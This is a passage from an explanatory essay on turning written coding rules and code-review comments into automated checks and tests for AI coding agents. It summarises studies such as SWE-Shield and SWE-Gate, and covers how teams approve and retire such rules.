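If no setting fits, someone has to write a new check. Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, tested four models on 113 checks from Android's official linter. One check warns against giving a security-related random number generator a fixed starting value, which would make its output predictable. The rule fits in a sentence, but the check has to find each call that sets the starting value, confirm that the call applies to this type of generator, and work out whether the value is fixed.

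When models were given only the description, 13% to 34% of their first attempts passed the linter's own tests. With error messages, relevant documentation and up to five attempts, the rate rose to 57% for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and 85% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Those error messages came partly from tests that Android's developers had already written, so a team with a new rule would have to write its own tests first to get the same help.

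Among the checks that ran but failed the tests, 87% missed violations, and almost half reported nothing. A test with an example of bad code, like the one for the colour rule, would expose such checks.

Some rules can't become checks by any route, because the finished code doesn't show whether anyone followed them.

### Learning from code reviews

Reviewers often explain why they rejected a solution, but the code itself rarely does. Django once had a bug that produced duplicate results, and an early fix used the function `distinct()`. The fix passed every test, but developers later removed it because it didn't work properly with the PostgreSQL database. Nearly ten years later, reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro tried to fix the same bug with `distinct()`, and its fix also passed every test.

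*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and presents SWE-Shield, a benchmark built from such discussions. A model reads each discussion six comments at a time and extracts the suggestions and the reasons for them. Another step checks whether the programmer changed the code accordingly. The system then merges similar suggestions into a "design constraint", which lists the possible solutions and when each is suitable.

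This produced 10,885 constraints, and two experienced developers judged 90.4% of a sample to be valid. Matching constraints to tasks was harder. The system proposed 2,458 pairings of a constraint with a task, and human reviewers kept 1,787 (73%). Even a valid rule can easily be matched to a task it doesn't apply to.

The final benchmark has 495 tasks from six projects. Agents running 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every applicable constraint in 33% to 50% of tasks. Whether a change passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it met the constraints. Showing agents the relevant constraints and asking them to revise their work reduced the share of changes with a violation only modestly. The largest reduction was 6.35 percentage points, from 37.15% to 30.80%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the models also passed fewer tests after the revision. These figures are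 approximate because three language models voted on whether each change broke a constraint, and their verdicts matched human judgments in 81% of sampled cases.

Tests give a firmer verdict. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, had models turn requirements from review comments into tests. In one task, an agent has to make a program reject data types that it can't save. The requirement from the review is that the error message should name the type:

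```python
# Does the repair work?
with pytest.raises(NotImplementedError):
    frame.to_stata(path)

# Does it meet the reviewer's requirement?
with pytest.raises(NotImplementedError, match="complex128"):
    frame.to_stata(path)
```

Each of the 303 tasks comes with one repair that passes only the first kind of test and another that passes both. This shows that the requirement adds something and that an agent can meet it. Four models attempted every task with the requirement in front of them and produced 644 working repairs, of which 221 broke it. Each model also attempted the tasks without seeing the requirement:

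| | Working repairs that met the requirement, unseen | The same, seen | Tasks with a working repair, unseen | The same, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.6% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.7% | 64.2% | 71.6% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54.2% | 64.4% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.8% | 46.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% |

Agents met the requirement more often when they could see it, but the weaker models then fixed fewer of the bugs. Each model attempted each task once under each condition, so some of that drop may be due to chance.

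SWE-Gate took its requirements from reviews in one set of projects and built similar tasks in 75 others, where agents had to follow those requirements. It left out comments on naming, formatting and documentation, as well as anything too vague to test. The experiment shows that some review comments can become tests, but it doesn't measure what share of a team's own comments could.

### Bad habits, lost exceptions and old reasons

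Suppose 30 of the 40 pages delete records without asking for confirmation. A tool that infers rules from the code could treat immediate deletion as the convention, and agents would then omit the confirmation step to follow it. Once a check enforces such a rule, all new code follows it, which adds to the apparent evidence for the rule. Human approval of the original code doesn't guarantee that it is sound, since Yu and colleagues found that some changes accepted by a project's developers broke that project's own design constraints.

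When a written rule is turned into an automated check, its exceptions are easy to lose. Google's JavaScript guide limits lines to 80 characters but forbids programmers to split import statements across lines, so imports are exempt from the limit. A check without that exception would reject a long import that the guide requires to stay on one line, and an agent couldn't satisfy both the check and the guide. Dang and colleagues told reviewers of their checking programs to reject any that ignored an exception in the rule.

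A rule can also stay in place after the reason for it is gone. If a team tells agents to run only some of the tests because the full set takes 20 minutes, the team should drop the rule once the full set takes one minute. Maintainers can tell that a rule is outdated only if the reason for it is recorded, as Tiktoken records why it repairs malformed text. He et al. warn that RepoNorm's files go out of date as a project changes, and that updating them still takes considerable work.

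### Approving and retiring a rule

Schwartz explains in *Style Guides and Rules* that rules at Google are mandatory unless someone approves an exception, while guidance is only recommended. An inferred convention should start as guidance, because the only evidence for it so far is that people have followed it. It should become a rule when someone who knows the reason for it agrees. For a button's colour, that person is probably a designer, and for a permission check, it is whoever is responsible for security.

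An agent can collect the evidence but shouldn't decide alone what becomes a rule, since a wrong rule affects every later change. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents will take over most reviewing, with people still approving high-risk changes and new kinds of architecture. RepoNorm has a web page where maintainers can accept or reject doubtful norms, although the coding experiments didn't use it. Few maintainers would read 450 norms carefully, so they should start with those that could do the most damage if wrong.

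The approver can add three lines to the norm:

```
Reason:       users deleted invoices by accident
Approved by:  the maintainer of the invoices page
Retire when:  users can undo every deletion
```

Complaints are one sign that a check needs changing or removing. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) lists reasons programmers ignore checks, including false alarms, warnings they can't act on, and warnings about problems that never occur in practice. *Tricorder*, a set of notes on Google's system for running such checks, adds that the author of a check has to keep false alarms low or risk having the check switched off.

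Automatic measures of a rule's value can mislead. Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues point out in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives* that counting warnings rewards noisy rules. They also consider the share of warnings that programmers fix a poor measure. That share is probably even less reliable with agents, which tend to do what they are told and so could fix nearly every warning from a pointless rule.

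When a team retires a rule, it should in one pull request remove the written instruction, the check and any comments that disable the check. The old pattern will still be in the code, and agents will keep copying it. The copying does little harm if the team merely no longer requires the pattern, but if the team wants something different, it has to convert the old code or write a new rule that takes priority over it.
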